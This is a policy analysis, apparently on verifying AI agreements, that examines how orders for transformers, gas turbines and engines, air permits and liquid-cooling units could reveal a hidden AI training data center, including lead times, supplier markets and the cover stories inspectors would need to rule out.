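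### The manufacturers and their steel

McDonnell says that only a handful of companies can make the largest transformers and describes Hitachi Energy as the leading manufacturer worldwide. Siemens Energy, HD Hyundai Electric, Prolec GE and Virginia Transformer are also expanding production for the US market. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova make high-voltage switchgear. Schneider Electric, ABB, Siemens and Eaton are among the large suppliers of medium-voltage equipment. Inspectors would also need records from Chinese manufacturers, which supply a large domestic market and export.

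The country that wants the information may have few of the relevant factories. In 2010, six US plants met about 15 percent of national demand for transformers of 60 MVA or more, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* gives a more recent figure of 80 percent for the imported share of large units.

New factories may change the list and the lead times. POWER reports that Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on a plant in South Boston, Virginia, which should be the largest of its kind in the country by 2028. Siemens Energy expects to begin production in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027. If these plants open as demand weakens, the queue could shrink quickly.

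Nearly all large transformers depend on grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals reduce the energy the core loses as its magnetic field reverses. Tuddenham reports that only one US mill makes this steel, so it might be possible to track the steel instead of the finished transformers.

A single site uses too little steel for that to work. Yao and Dvorkin estimate that conventional transformers contain 1,030 tons of steel per gigavolt-ampere (1,000 MVA) of capacity, and data-center transformers about 446 tons. Three 100 MVA units and 79 of the smaller data-center transformers would contain nearly 400 tons. They also estimate that US manufacturing of grid equipment used 486,000 tons of steel in 2024, so the site would account for less than 0.1% of that. These figures include the steel in tanks and frames, so the site would use even less core steel.

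Steel records could be more useful if a government tried to build its own secret transformer factory. The factory would need a regular supply of specialized steel, and a mill would notice a new industrial customer more readily than a few extra tons ordered by an existing one.

The steel bottleneck does not explain the whole transformer shortage. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* reports that the price of grain-oriented steel fell 60 to 70 percent while transformers remained expensive. In Yao and Dvorkin's model, copper runs short first, in 2027. But manufacturers keep data on factory capacity private, so the model infers production limits from the supply of materials and cannot show whether materials or factory capacity limits production more.

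### Everyone else who buys transformers

Since 2019, demand has grown fastest for equipment that data centers do not usually buy themselves. According to POWER, demand rose 274 percent for generator step-up units, 116 percent for substation transformers and 34 percent for distribution transformers. Solar farms, wind farms and gas plants need step-up units. Utilities also replace old equipment. The U.S. Department of Energy estimated that the average large transformer in the United States was already about 40 years old in 2014.

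In Yao and Dvorkin's results, data centers' own transformers are a small share of the grid equipment the country needs. In the study's baseline scenario, data centers are 4.7 GVA short of transformers in 2030, which is 40.2 percent of what they require. They therefore require about 11.7 GVA, or 1.6 percent of the 753.6 GVA of all grid equipment needed that year. Most of the rest is transformers for the grid.

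That seems hard to reconcile with Tuddenham's report that data centers could cause up to two-thirds of the equipment shortfall. The likely explanation is that a data center also creates demand far from its own site. Power plants need step-up transformers to generate the extra electricity, and utilities need more transformers to deliver it. These orders are in power companies' names, and their specifications describe substations that may serve many customers. An inspector looking only for orders from computing firms would miss them.

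Data centers are quickly increasing their purchases of electrical equipment. Penrod (2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*) reports that Hubbell, a US electrical equipment supplier, increased its sales to data centers by more than 80 percent year over year in the third quarter of 2026. Its sales to utilities slowed, while demand from light industry stayed strong. These figures cover only one company and don't include the share of its sales that goes to data centers. If they reflect the wider market, an order is increasingly likely to be for a data center, but nearly all data centers are lawful.

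Some innocent buyers also look suspicious. The American Public Power Association, citing Wood Mackenzie, reports that about 600 gigawatts of proposed US data centers are still seeking power, while 183 gigawatts have signed construction or supply agreements. The 600 gigawatts equals 4,000 sites of 150 MW each. Many of these projects will never be built, and some developers probably apply in several places, but the developer of any project might try to secure a transformer before its site is confirmed.

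Utilities also order transformers as spares, with no specific project in mind. *Electricity Grid* (2023), a report by the US Congress's auditing office, GAO, examines the difficulty utilities have keeping enough spares. Someone secretly building a data center could claim that its own transformer was a spare, which would be plausible until someone checked whether it was in storage.

Inspectors could rule out many of these buyers by checking each large transformer against grid plans, power-plant permits and known factories. An order for 300 MVA is much stronger evidence if none of these records shows a new load at the site.

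### A shortage of transformers or of factory slots?

Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply in 2025 would fall 30 percent short of demand for power transformers and 10 percent short for distribution transformers. POWER also reports that some equipment brokers disagree. They say there is no real shortage and that utilities wait because they insist on familiar suppliers and their own specifications.

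The disagreement is partly about which buyers are meant. Schierenbeck told McDonnell that Hitachi Energy adds capacity only when customers commit to using it, and that those who still buy one transformer at a time will need luck to get a slot. So factory capacity can be short overall while a flexible or well-connected buyer gets equipment fairly soon. The brokers also have a reason to play down the shortage, because they earn money by finding equipment that others have overlooked.

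For an inspector, the average wait matters less than the wait of a government determined to move quickly. In *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), Yury Dvorkin says that utilities have to outbid data-center developers who can pay a premium for speed. A hidden builder could pay that premium too. Even at an assumed $10 million each, three large transformers would cost $30 million, about half a percent of the $5.7 billion that Epoch AI's cost model gives for a facility of this size, so doubling the price would hardly affect the budget. The builder's lead time could therefore be well below 128 weeks even when the market average is not, and even without using refurbished units or a site that already has a substation.

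pv magazine reports that some developers now buy a place on the production line before they have settled on a site. This early reservation may include only a buyer's name, a rough size and a delivery period. The buyer provides the final voltages, impedance and address later, when the factory needs them to complete the design.

Suppose a buyer reserves a slot 128 weeks before delivery and supplies the design details 40 weeks before delivery. If the inspector treats the reservation as suspicious, the warning time is 114 weeks, as before. If recognition can begin only when the details arrive, the warning time falls by 88 weeks, to 40 + 12 − 26 = 26 weeks.

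Reservations also make it harder to tell from an order who will eventually use the equipment. A developer might cancel its data center and sell the slot, or a utility might reserve several slots under a long-term contract and assign them later. Neither is evidence of cheating. Suppliers would have to report transfers and changes of destination as well as new orders, because an inspector relying on an accurate first report could still go to the wrong site.

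A builder that generates its own power may not need a large transformer. Generators that produce electricity at medium voltage can feed the campus network directly, without a connection to a transmission line. According to pv magazine, large data-center developers are increasingly considering on-site generation to avoid the queues for grid connections. Such a site would still need medium-voltage switchgear and dozens of small transformers, but the turbines or engines might then have the longest lead time.

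## What do orders for gas turbines, engines and backup generators reveal?

A site that generates its own electricity can avoid the long wait for a large transformer, but it needs generators that run day and night. Diesel backup generators are a separate purchase and run only during tests and outages, perhaps a few dozen hours a year.

A builder who stays off the public grid to avoid a utility's notice therefore has to buy generating equipment, unless the site can use an existing power plant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that some data centers get their power from off-site plants, which images of the data center may not show. A government could run a private line from an old power station without ordering any generators.

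### How many generators would the reference facility need?

Most captive power plants burn natural gas. Heavy-duty turbines are large and made for power stations, while aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, as a car engine burns gasoline. Fuel cells convert gas into electricity chemically, without burning it.

Two recent orders show the typical sizes of large gas engines. The Finnish manufacturer Wärtsilä sold 40 engines totaling 412 MW, or 10.3 MW each, to an off-grid data center in Ohio (Wärtsilä, 2026). It is also supplying 42 larger engines totaling 790 MW, or 18.8 MW each, to another off-grid site, in Texas (Wärtsilä, 2026). The other sizes in this table are round figures for common models.

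| Generator | Some of the makers | Size of one unit (MW) | Units for 150 MW, with one spare | Units for 210 MW, with one spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | 300 | 2 | 2 |
| Aeroderivative turbine | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Baker Hughes | 35 | 6 | 7 |
| Small industrial turbine | Solar Turbines (part of Caterpillar), Siemens Energy | 16 | 11 | 15 |
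| Large gas engine | Wärtsilä | 18.8 | 9 | 13 |
| Medium gas engine | Wärtsilä | 10.3 | 16 | 22 |
| Small gas engine | Caterpillar, Jenbacher | 2.5 | 61 | 85 |
| Fuel cell module | Bloom Energy | 0.3 | 501 | 701 |

The 150 MW column is based on the facility's typical draw, and the 210 MW column on the upper estimate of its capacity. An operator with dozens of small units would want more than one spare because several would usually be under repair.

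Heavy-duty turbines are a poor fit for a site of this size. One turbine can carry the whole load, so buying a spare doubles the number of turbines needed, and the turbine in use would run at only half its capacity, which wastes fuel. Smaller turbines and engines let the operator add power in steps and lose only a fraction of that power when a unit fails.

An order for small gas engines can look like an order for backup generators. Backing up 150 MW with a 20 percent reserve takes 60 diesel sets of 3 MW each, and about 61 gas engines of 2.5 MW each could power the same site permanently. According to Asianet Newsable's *Caterpillar Sees Strong Growth In Energy Segment Fueled By AI Infrastructure Demand*, a planned 4 GW data-center campus in Utah will get its main power from gas engines of this class, the Caterpillar G3520K. To tell the two purchases apart, an inspector would need to know what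 fuel the units burn and how many hours a year the buyer plans to run them.

Even a diesel generator may not be for emergencies. A news agency report in Rhein-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden* (2026) mentions that diesel generators supply some US data centers. Running a large site on diesel would be hard to hide for long because of the fuel deliveries. A diesel generator burns about a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a steady 150 MW would take 900,000 liters a day, or 30 tanker trucks carrying 30,000 liters each.

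### Order books and delivery dates

Gas turbine manufacturers have sold much of their output years ahead. Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026) reports that GE Vernova had firm orders and slot reservations for 122 GW of gas turbines in the third quarter of 2026 and aimed for at least 130 GW by the end of the year. GE Vernova (2025) reported 62 GW a year earlier.

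GE Vernova signed contracts for 20 GW and shipped 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). At 3 GW a quarter, 122 GW would take about ten years to deliver. The actual wait is probably much shorter, because shipments vary from quarter to quarter and the company is paying to expand production, but a new customer would still have many others ahead of it.

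The reference facility's 150 MW is about 0.1 percent of the 122 GW total, so an inspector who watched only the total would miss it. The inspector would learn more from the number of machines. GE Vernova's second-quarter orders included 52 heavy-duty and 61 aeroderivative turbines. Six aeroderivatives for a hidden site would be about a tenth of that quarter's aeroderivative orders, and an inspector could plausibly ask about all 61.

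Siemens Energy's order backlog was €164 billion at the end of its financial year in September 2026, which Rhein-Zeitung describes as almost four times annual revenue. The backlog covers grid equipment and other products as well as turbines. Orders at its gas division rose 45.9 percent over the year to €32.8 billion, according to *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı* (2026).

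Customers pay to reserve turbines before they are built. MarketBeat reports that GE Vernova gained $6.4 billion in cash from working capital in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because customers made larger down payments on orders and reservations. Someone who wanted a new turbine for a hidden data center would probably have to pay the manufacturer years before delivery. A bank or auditor could see that payment even if the reservation named no site.

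Caterpillar makes gas engines, diesel generators and, through Solar Turbines, small turbines. Its total backlog reached a record $78.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TradingPedia's *Caterpillar Earnings Beat Fails to Ease Growth Fears* (2026), but that figure also includes construction and mining machinery. Head Topics' *Caterpillar profitiert vom KI-Boom* (2026) describes an agreement to supply 2 GW of gas engines and batteries to a single computing campus from 2027.

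The two Wärtsilä orders include dates, so we can estimate warning times. The company announced the Ohio order in April 2026 and expects the plant to start commercial operation in early 2028, about 95 weeks later. Subtracting the 26-week recognition delay used for transformers leaves about 70 weeks of warning. The Texas engines are due for delivery in 2028 and the plant should be fully operational in late 2029, which would leave roughly 160 weeks.

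These times could be shorter. Manufacturers often schedule delivery to suit a customer's construction, and 42 engines take longer to install than the nine that could power the reference facility. A site might also start computing once its first few engines are ready. Fuel cells could shorten the warning time much further, since Bloom Energy advertises delivery within months.

Both announcements give the state, the engine model, the number of engines and the total capacity, but neither names the customer. Anyone could learn the size of the power plants for these two lawful projects nearly two years before they were due to operate. Someone building a hidden data center would ask the manufacturer not to publish anything, so inspectors would need access to the manufacturer's order book.

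As with transformers, an AI agreement could shorten the queue for generators. TradingPedia reports that Caterpillar's backlog was already growing more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, as investors worried about resistance to data centers and calls to rein in AI. If governments halted projects that had already received their generators, the owners would want to sell them. Someone building a hidden data center could then buy nearly new generators without waiting. Inspectors would need a register of the generators at halted sites before the owners started selling.

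### Gas, service and spare parts

After delivery, a captive power plant needs fuel every day and regular maintenance. Wärtsilä says its Texas engines use about 6,800 British thermal units (Btu) of fuel per kilowatt-hour, an efficiency of 50 percent. At that rate, generating a steady 150 MW takes about 24.5 billion Btu a day, or roughly 24 million cubic feet of natural gas. A turbine with an efficiency of 40 percent would need a quarter more.

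The builder escapes the electric utility's attention, but a pipeline company normally has to supply that much gas and would know the site's location and daily consumption. Sites beside a gas field are an exception, because the field's owner can pipe gas straight to the generators. If the same government controls the field and the data center, an outside inspector may find no gas contract.

A service agreement brings factory engineers to the site, but the lack of one is not suspicious, since Wärtsilä says only about 35 percent of its operating engines are covered. Maintenance crews also learn only where a machine is when they visit, and buyers can move machines after delivery, as happened with the Siemens turbines that reached Crimea.

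Orders for spare parts better indicate how a site uses its generators. A turbine that needs a major inspection every 25,000 hours would reach its first one in the third year if it ran continuously, or 8,760 hours a year, but would take 500 years if it ran only 50 hours a year as backup. So if a buyer declares 60 gas engines as emergency backup and then orders spark plugs and filters every few months, the engines are probably running all the time. Fuel cells also need regular purchases, because operators must replace the stacks that produce the electricity after several years.

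Most of this evidence appears only once the site is running, so it can help inspectors find a violation but can't warn them of one in advance. The exceptions are the gas connection, which the builder must arrange before the generators can start, and, in many countries, the air permit.

### Air permits as evidence

Data centers with diesel backup generators normally need an air quality permit, because the generators pollute when they run. Sites with gas turbines need one too. Epoch AI uses these permits to find the number of backup generators and the capacity of each, and multiplying the two gives an estimate of the site's size. The applications often also contain blueprints, the planned number of buildings, the address and the owner's name. Permits have sometimes given Epoch AI the precise address of a data center it couldn't locate from satellite images alone.

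Estimating a data center's power capacity from its backup generators depends on how much of the load the operator wants to back up. Total backup capacity often matches peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that it is sometimes much lower, and increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Ten 3 MW generators could support a 25 MW data center with a 20 percent reserve. The same generators could instead back up only the storage, network and cooling pumps of a training site several times larger. Plans may also change after the permit, so Epoch AI checks them against the cooling equipment that appears in later images.

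Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power capacity of each building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. Some came from direct reports, and others from models based on cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The close agreement between different methods is reassuring, but Abilene is one of the most publicized data centers in the world, and nobody was trying to mislead the analysts.

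Permits are much less useful for detecting a site that a government is hiding, because the government can exempt the site from the permit system or classify the application. Countries and even local authorities also vary widely in what they publish. Permits work best for detecting a company that is hiding computing capacity from its own government, or in a country where officials cannot easily stop a local environmental agency from disclosing information. Epoch AI's database draws on satellite images, permits and company statements, but Epoch estimates that it covers only 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent.

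### xAI's turbines in Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists describes the best-documented comparison of generators with permits, at xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, which is separate from the Colossus 2 warehouse. In 2024 xAI obtained permission for 15 temporary gas turbines. A photographer flew over the site for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, on March 31, 2025, and by April observers had counted 35 turbines. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19 shows 12 turbines.

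In May 2025 the local utility was delivering 150 MW, half of what xAI had requested, and was still building a substation for the rest. On-site turbines let xAI expand the data center before the full grid connection was ready.

In a sharp enough image, analysts can tell turbines from backup generators by their shape. A turbine has a round exhaust stack, a square air filter and a curved cap. The turbines at Colossus stand in rows facing the same way. Backup generators look like smaller, pale shipping containers lined up near the building and, unlike cooling units, have no visible fans on top.

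The Federation calls the extra 20 turbines a clear violation of the permits. Whether or not they broke the permits, the official record understated how much generating equipment was on the site. Comparing a document with a photograph was enough to show this, and the same method would work under an AI agreement if operators had to declare their generators.

However, the observers already knew where Colossus was and had paid for a flight to look at it. The case shows that outsiders can check a known site, but it is much weaker evidence that they could find an unknown one. Counting turbines also leaves the total capacity uncertain, since 35 turbines would supply 175 MW at 5 MW each but 560 MW at 16 MW each. A turbine's presence doesn't prove that it is running, although Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to work out whether a data center is operating.

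The word "temporary" in the first permit also matters for procurement tracking, because operators can rent temporary turbines that a rental company may have bought years earlier for other customers. The manufacturer would then receive no new order, so an inspectorate would also need rental companies' records, including those showing where each machine is now.

### Why a training site may skip backup generators

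A bank or a search engine loses customers when its computers stop, but an outage mostly just delays a training run. The software regularly saves the model's current state (a checkpoint), and the operator can restart from the last one.

An operator who only trains models could reasonably decide to do without backup generators and accept the outages. If a site saves a checkpoint every hour and has five two-hour power cuts a year, it loses 10 hours to the cuts themselves. Each cut also destroys half an hour of work on average, and restarting the cluster might take another hour, which adds 7.5 hours over the year. The total of 17.5 hours is 0.2 percent of the year. Sixty diesel generators of 3 MW would cost about $180 million at an assumed $1 million per megawatt, or about 3 percent of the facility's estimated cost of $5.7 billion.

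The operator would still want some backup power. Batteries could keep the computers on for the few minutes they need to save their work, and a few generators could run pumps and control systems. At an off-grid site, spare engines or turbines already do the job of most backup generators. But such a site might need more batteries than an ordinary data center, because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, which can change the load faster than an engine can adjust its output. The 2 GW order that Head Topics describes combined gas engines with batteries.

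Finding no bulk order for diesel generators is weak evidence that there is no hidden site. Suppose that 30 percent of hidden training sites place such an order, and 3 percent of other unexplained buyers do. An order then multiplies the odds of a hidden site by 10 (0.30 / 0.03), while the absence of one multiplies them by about 0.72 (0.70 / 0.97), a small reduction. Finding no order for captive power equipment is stronger evidence against a large site that is off the grid and has no private line to an existing plant, because such a site cannot run without its own generation.

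### Hospitals, oil fields, utilities and mines

How suspicious a generator order looks depends on who else might plausibly have placed it. Caterpillar's sales give a rough idea of the mix of buyers. Its power and energy division sold $7.3 billion of products and services to outside customers in the third quarter of 2026, of which power generation made up 47 percent, oil and gas 31 percent and other industrial uses 22 percent (Caterpillar, 2026). Power generation sales had grown 30 percent in a year, mainly through turbines and large engines for data centers. But power generation sales also include generators for other buyers, so 47 percent is an upper limit on the data-center share.

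Utilities probably buy a larger share of the biggest turbines. More than half of GE Vernova's contracted gigawatts are for its HA models, heavy-duty turbines that the company expects to run almost continuously, and most of these are too large for a typical data center. *Siemens Energy will Tempo nach Rekordjahr hoch halten* (cash.ch, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, described data centers as only part of the company's business. By contrast, Wärtsilä had sold 2.4 GW of large engines to US data centers by April 2026 in just five orders, so a single customer can account for dozens of machines.

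Hospitals are usually easy to rule out because a hospital may buy several diesel generators for backup power but has little use for 60. Inspectors could overlook a hidden site if its operator spread the purchases among enough dealers that they looked like orders from a dozen hospitals, but all the generators would still have to arrive at one place.

Utilities often buy turbines and engines in the same sizes as data centers do. But their plants usually have a public license and feed the grid, and inspectors can compare an order with the utility's plans. If a utility orders nine large engines for a plant that isn't in its plans and has no transmission line, the claim that they will supply the grid looks weak.

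Orders from oil and gas companies are harder to interpret, because these companies use gas engines in remote places and have their own fuel. Many of the engines drive compressors that push gas through pipelines, and an engine sold without an electric generator cannot power a data center until someone adds one. But oilfield service companies also buy complete generators and supply power to others. Head Topics reports that Caterpillar agreed to sell up to 2.1 GW of generating capacity by 2031 to ProPetro, a Texas oilfield services company. The full 2.1 GW could power 14 facilities the size of the reference facility. Inspectors would need to know where ProPetro and similar companies sent each generator.

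A remote mine may be the best cover story for a hidden data center's power equipment. A mine can need 100 MW or more of on-site power around the clock, far from the grid, with its own switchgear and sometimes its own gas supply, so the two orders might look identical. The sites should look different, because a working mine also has a pit or shaft, heavy trucks and growing piles of waste rock. A real mine could still hide a data center beside it, and inspectors would have to check whether the mine's crushers and pumps could use all the electricity its generators produce.

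## Does liquid-cooling equipment identify AI facilities?

Orders for cooling equipment can help an inspector tell a data center from a mine. Both can order the same generators, but a mine doesn't need to pipe coolant to thousands of processors. However, some cooling equipment goes into almost any large building, and a site with older chips may not need specialized cooling.

### Why racks above 100 kW need liquid

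Schulz (2026) reports in *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* that a few years ago, designers planned data centers for racks of 5 to 10 kW. Racks of AI chips can now exceed 200 kW.

Air carries too little heat to cool a 130 kW rack. Warming a cubic meter by 1°C takes about 1.2 kilojoules for air and about 4,180 for water. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through the rack, the rack needs 130 / (1.2 × 15) = 7.2 cubic meters of air per second, a wind of about 20 kilometers per hour through its whole front. Two liters of water per second, warming by the same 15°C, would carry the same heat.

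Air cooling is also limited by how much heat it can remove from each square centimeter of a chip. Upsite's *In the Absence of a Liquid Cooling Supply Chain* cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that puts this limit at roughly 80 to 100 watts. An H100 is already close to it, giving off 700 watts from a main chip of about 8 square centimeters and the memory beside it. The market research firm Dell'Oro expects the most powerful chips to exceed 4,000 watts by 2029.

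### From the cold plate to the cooling tower

In direct-to-chip cooling, the most common kind of liquid cooling, coolant flows through fine channels in a cold plate, a metal block that sits on the processor. Hoses connect the cold plates to a manifold, a pipe in the rack that supplies coolant to each server and collects it afterward. Quick-disconnect couplings seal themselves when a technician removes a server, so the coolant doesn't spill onto the electronics.

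The warm coolant then flows to a coolant distribution unit. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) explains that this unit transfers heat between two closed loops without mixing their liquids. One loop serves the computers and the other runs to the building's cooling plant. Keeping them separate prevents dirt in the building's water from clogging the cold plates.

The building's loop releases the heat outdoors. A dry cooler, essentially a large radiator with fans, can do this when the outside air is cooler than the water. Otherwise the site needs a chiller, which uses a compressor to cool the water further. Air-cooled chillers release the heat directly into the outside air, while water-cooled ones usually pass it to a cooling tower.

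| Part | Particular to dense computing? | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Cold plate | Mostly, if the maker shaped it for a particular chip | Supercomputers; makers of power electronics use other shapes |
| Rack manifold | Yes | Supercomputers |
| Quick-disconnect coupling | Partly | Factories, makers of medical and military equipment |
| Coolant distribution unit | Yes | Supercomputers, some cryptocurrency mines |
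| Dry cooler | No | Factories, power plants, supermarkets |
| Chiller | No | Hospitals, hotels, offices |
| Cooling tower | No | Large buildings, refineries, power plants |

GII Research, which sells market reports, estimates that the indoor parts make up 70 percent of a liquid-cooling system's value, and that the coolant distribution unit alone makes up 25 percent. So a builder spends more on these specialized parts than on the ordinary ones.

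### How many units would the reference facility need?

Liquid doesn't remove all the heat, because fans usually still cool the power supplies and some other electronics. Suppose liquid removes 80 percent. The reference facility's computing equipment draws 150 MW, so the liquid would carry 150 × 0.80 = 120 MW. LiquidStack's *CDU-1MW Coolant Distribution Unit* (2026) lists a capacity of 1,350 kW (1.35 MW) per unit. The facility would need 120 / 1.35 = 88.9, or 89 units, and one spare for every ten would bring the order to 98.

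The number of coolant distribution units (CDUs) the facility would need depends heavily on the model. Supermicro's *In-Rack Coolant Distribution Unit (CDU)* describes a unit of up to 250 kW that serves a single rack. The facility would need 1,154 of these, one in each of its 130 kW racks. At the other extreme, Data Center Frontier's *From Row-Level CDUs to Facility-Scale Cooling* describes an 8 MW-class system for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and 15 would be enough.

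Inspectors should therefore add up cooling capacity instead of counting cabinets, and they would also need to agree on how to measure it. LiquidStack's unit has "1MW" in its name but a capacity of 1.35 MW. Recording it as 1 MW would leave out about a quarter of its capacity, which is far too large an error for a material balance meant to find one hidden site.

Newer chips would make the order smaller. Epoch AI projects 44 MW per 100,000 H100-equivalents for Google's Omaha site, and the same calculation with that figure gives about 26 units.

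Lawful orders can be larger than any of these. LiquidStack (2026) announced a 300 MW order from an unnamed US data-center operator for several sites. The reference facility would need 40 percent of that capacity. Only a count at each declared site would show whether the operator had diverted some of the units.

### The manufacturers and their delivery times

Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Liquid Cooling Market to Approach $7 Billion by 2029* (2026) puts worldwide sales at close to $3 billion in 2025. It names Vertiv as the market leader, says that CoolIT, nVent and Boyd also hold strong positions, and describes Aaon as growing rapidly. In 2023 the leaders were CoolIT, Boyd and Motivair, according to the title of Dell'Oro Group's *CoolIT Systems, Boyd, and Motivair Lead Nascent Market in 2023*. Because the leading suppliers changed within two years, an inspectorate would have to update its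 list of suppliers often.

Dell'Oro's announcement ranks companies without giving their percentage shares, and other published figures don't supply them. *The race to own liquid cooling for data centres* (Patel, 2026) reports that Boyd had forecast $1.5 billion in liquid-cooling sales when the electrical company Eaton agreed to buy it. That is half of Dell'Oro's total for the 2025 market, but it is not a reliable estimate of Boyd's share, because the forecast is probably for a later year and Boyd may count parts that Dell'Oro does not.

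Larger companies have bought several liquid-cooling specialists. Eaton completed its purchase of Boyd in March 2026, Trane bought LiquidStack the same month, and Schneider Electric holds a controlling stake in Motivair. Eaton and Schneider Electric also make switchgear, so this could help inspectors: one company's records might show both electrical and cooling equipment going to the same address.

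Delivery times are harder to establish. In an interview from about spring 2025 for Fierce Network's *AI boom heats up demand for data center cooling tech*, LiquidStack's chief executive said that demand for coolant distribution units was four to five times supply and that he had heard a competitor was quoting a year for delivery. The delivery claim needs some caution because he was describing a rival while promoting his own factory's expansion.

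Reports from 2026 suggest that cooling equipment remains in demand but don't give a comparable figure. Converge Digest's *Dell’Oro* (2026) reports that sales of data-center cooling equipment grew nearly 50 percent in a year and that data-center equipment manufacturers had record order backlogs. Resident's *Chiller Lead Times Now Set the Construction Calendar* (2026) says that chillers, cooling towers and pumps can take "many months" to arrive and that developers often reserve equipment before finishing the building's design.

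Assuming the same installation time and recognition delay as for transformers, a delivery time of 52 weeks gives 38 weeks of warning. If delivery takes 12 weeks, the site starts running two weeks before anyone understands the order. The shorter delivery time is more likely under an AI agreement, because AI data centers are the main customers.

Some builders may order cooling equipment earlier than they need to. *Trane launches LiquidStack CDU 2.X for AI data centres* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a unit for operators who choose their cooling before their chips. An early order gives inspectors more time, but if the unit works with many kinds of chip, they can infer less about which chips the buyer has.

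### Do new suppliers undo the advantage?

An order for 89 coolant distribution units is strong evidence of dense computing, but an inspector can use it only if they learn of the order. A builder could hide the purchase by buying from a company that nobody is watching instead of an established manufacturer.

New suppliers of coolant distribution units (CDUs) appear quickly. Data Centre & Network News' *Carrier launches CDU with 2°C ATD* reports that Carrier, an air-conditioning company, introduced CDUs of 1.3 to 5 MW in January 2026. Two months later, Tecnair, a Panasonic company, presented 400 and 800 kW models, according to the same outlet's *Tecnair launches new CDUs for data centre cooling*. The server manufacturer Supermicro also sells its own CDUs, with capacities of up to 1.8 MW, according to its *In-Row Coolant Distribution Unit (CDU)*.

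The main components of a coolant distribution unit (CDU) are ordinary industrial goods. Extrcool's *Scaling AI Infrastructure with Custom Data Center Liquid Cooling CDU Solutions* describes the company's custom cabinets of more than 1 MW, which contain stainless steel plate heat exchangers and pairs of pumps. Dairies and chemical plants use the same kind of heat exchanger. Danfoss, an industrial supplier, sells modular components to companies developing CDUs.

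On the other hand, established companies have paid a lot to avoid developing the technology themselves. Creative Strategies' *Liquid Cooling* counts more than $15 billion in deals and says the buyers could not have built the same capability in the time the market allowed. Patel likewise argues that the technical barrier is too high for air-conditioning companies to enter the market quickly on their own.

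These accounts are compatible. A company that sells to Amazon or Microsoft needs a proven product and engineers who can service it around the world, while a government supplying its own secret site needs only about 90 working units. It can test them for as long as it likes, install extra pumps and accept some leaks. A country with a competent maker of industrial pumps and heat exchangers could probably produce the units within a year or two, although it would have to share the secret with that company's engineers.

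Low barriers to entry therefore make it much less reassuring when inspectors find no order, though a known order is just as suspicious. These barriers matter less when a private company is hiding a site from its own government, because the company would have more trouble setting up a secret manufacturer and would probably prefer a supplier with a warranty. LiquidStack says its units are on Nvidia's list of recommended vendors, and lawful builders have good reason to choose from such a list.

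Tracking the smaller parts would not fully solve the problem. A GB200 rack has 27 liquid-cooled trays, each with a supply and a return coupling, so 1,154 racks need about 62,000 couplings. An order that large would be conspicuous, but server manufacturers usually install the couplings and cold plates at the factory, so a builder who smuggles in complete racks gets these parts with them. If the racks also contain their own coolant distribution units, the builder may not need to order those separately either.

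Installing liquid-cooling equipment could also reveal it to outsiders. Uptime Institute's *Coolant distribution units can complicate commissioning* (2026) says that good practice for testing liquid-cooled sites is still developing. Builders therefore have reason to hire outside specialists to flush the pipes and test the system, and those specialists would see where the equipment was and how much there was. Vertiv bought one such company, PurgeRite.

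### Supercomputers and cryptocurrency mines

Supercomputers used liquid cooling before AI data centers became its main market. According to Dell'Oro, the largest group of customers in 2023 was enterprises, a category that includes supercomputing centers. By early 2026, the largest cloud companies accounted for a substantial share of sales, and much of the rest was for data centers where companies rent space, often for AI.

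Liquid-cooling equipment bought for a large supercomputer could still support AI training, though. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, draws about 30 MW and contains more than 40,000 accelerators that could train AI models. An agreement would probably have to cover machines like this, but a military laboratory might refuse to let foreign inspectors see one. The inspectors would then know that an order had gone to a real supercomputing center, but not how the center was using the machine.

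Cryptocurrency mines are easier to check. LiquidStack lists blockchain data centers among its customers, and some mining machines come with water cooling. But most Bitcoin mining chips perform only one calculation and cannot train AI models, so an inspector who can enter the building can quickly tell a mine from an AI facility. An owner could still use a mine as cover for ordering cooling equipment, particularly if they planned to replace the mining machines with AI hardware later.

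### Cooling equipment at different sizes

The outdoor equipment depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that cooling towers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. The three smaller sizes in this table come from their analysis.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate heat (MW) | Likely outdoor equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 | Several very large cooling towers, or rows of chillers | Power plants and heavy industry |
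| 10,000 | 10 | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | 43% of US commercial buildings above about 18,500 m², but 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | 1 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 0.1 | Small condensers beside a 12-meter container | Similar packaged units cool 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents buys much the same cooling equipment as a hotel, which is one reason detection becomes difficult below about 10 MW.

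Chillers are common products, but an order large enough for the reference facility would be unusual. xAI uses 119 chillers for about 200 MW. At that ratio, a 150 MW site would need about 90, and few hospitals would need that many. But if the builder chose cooling towers as large as Google's in Omaha, where seven remove about 210 MW of heat, five would be enough. They would evaporate roughly 5 million liters of water a day, so the builder would need a river, wells or a cooperative water company.

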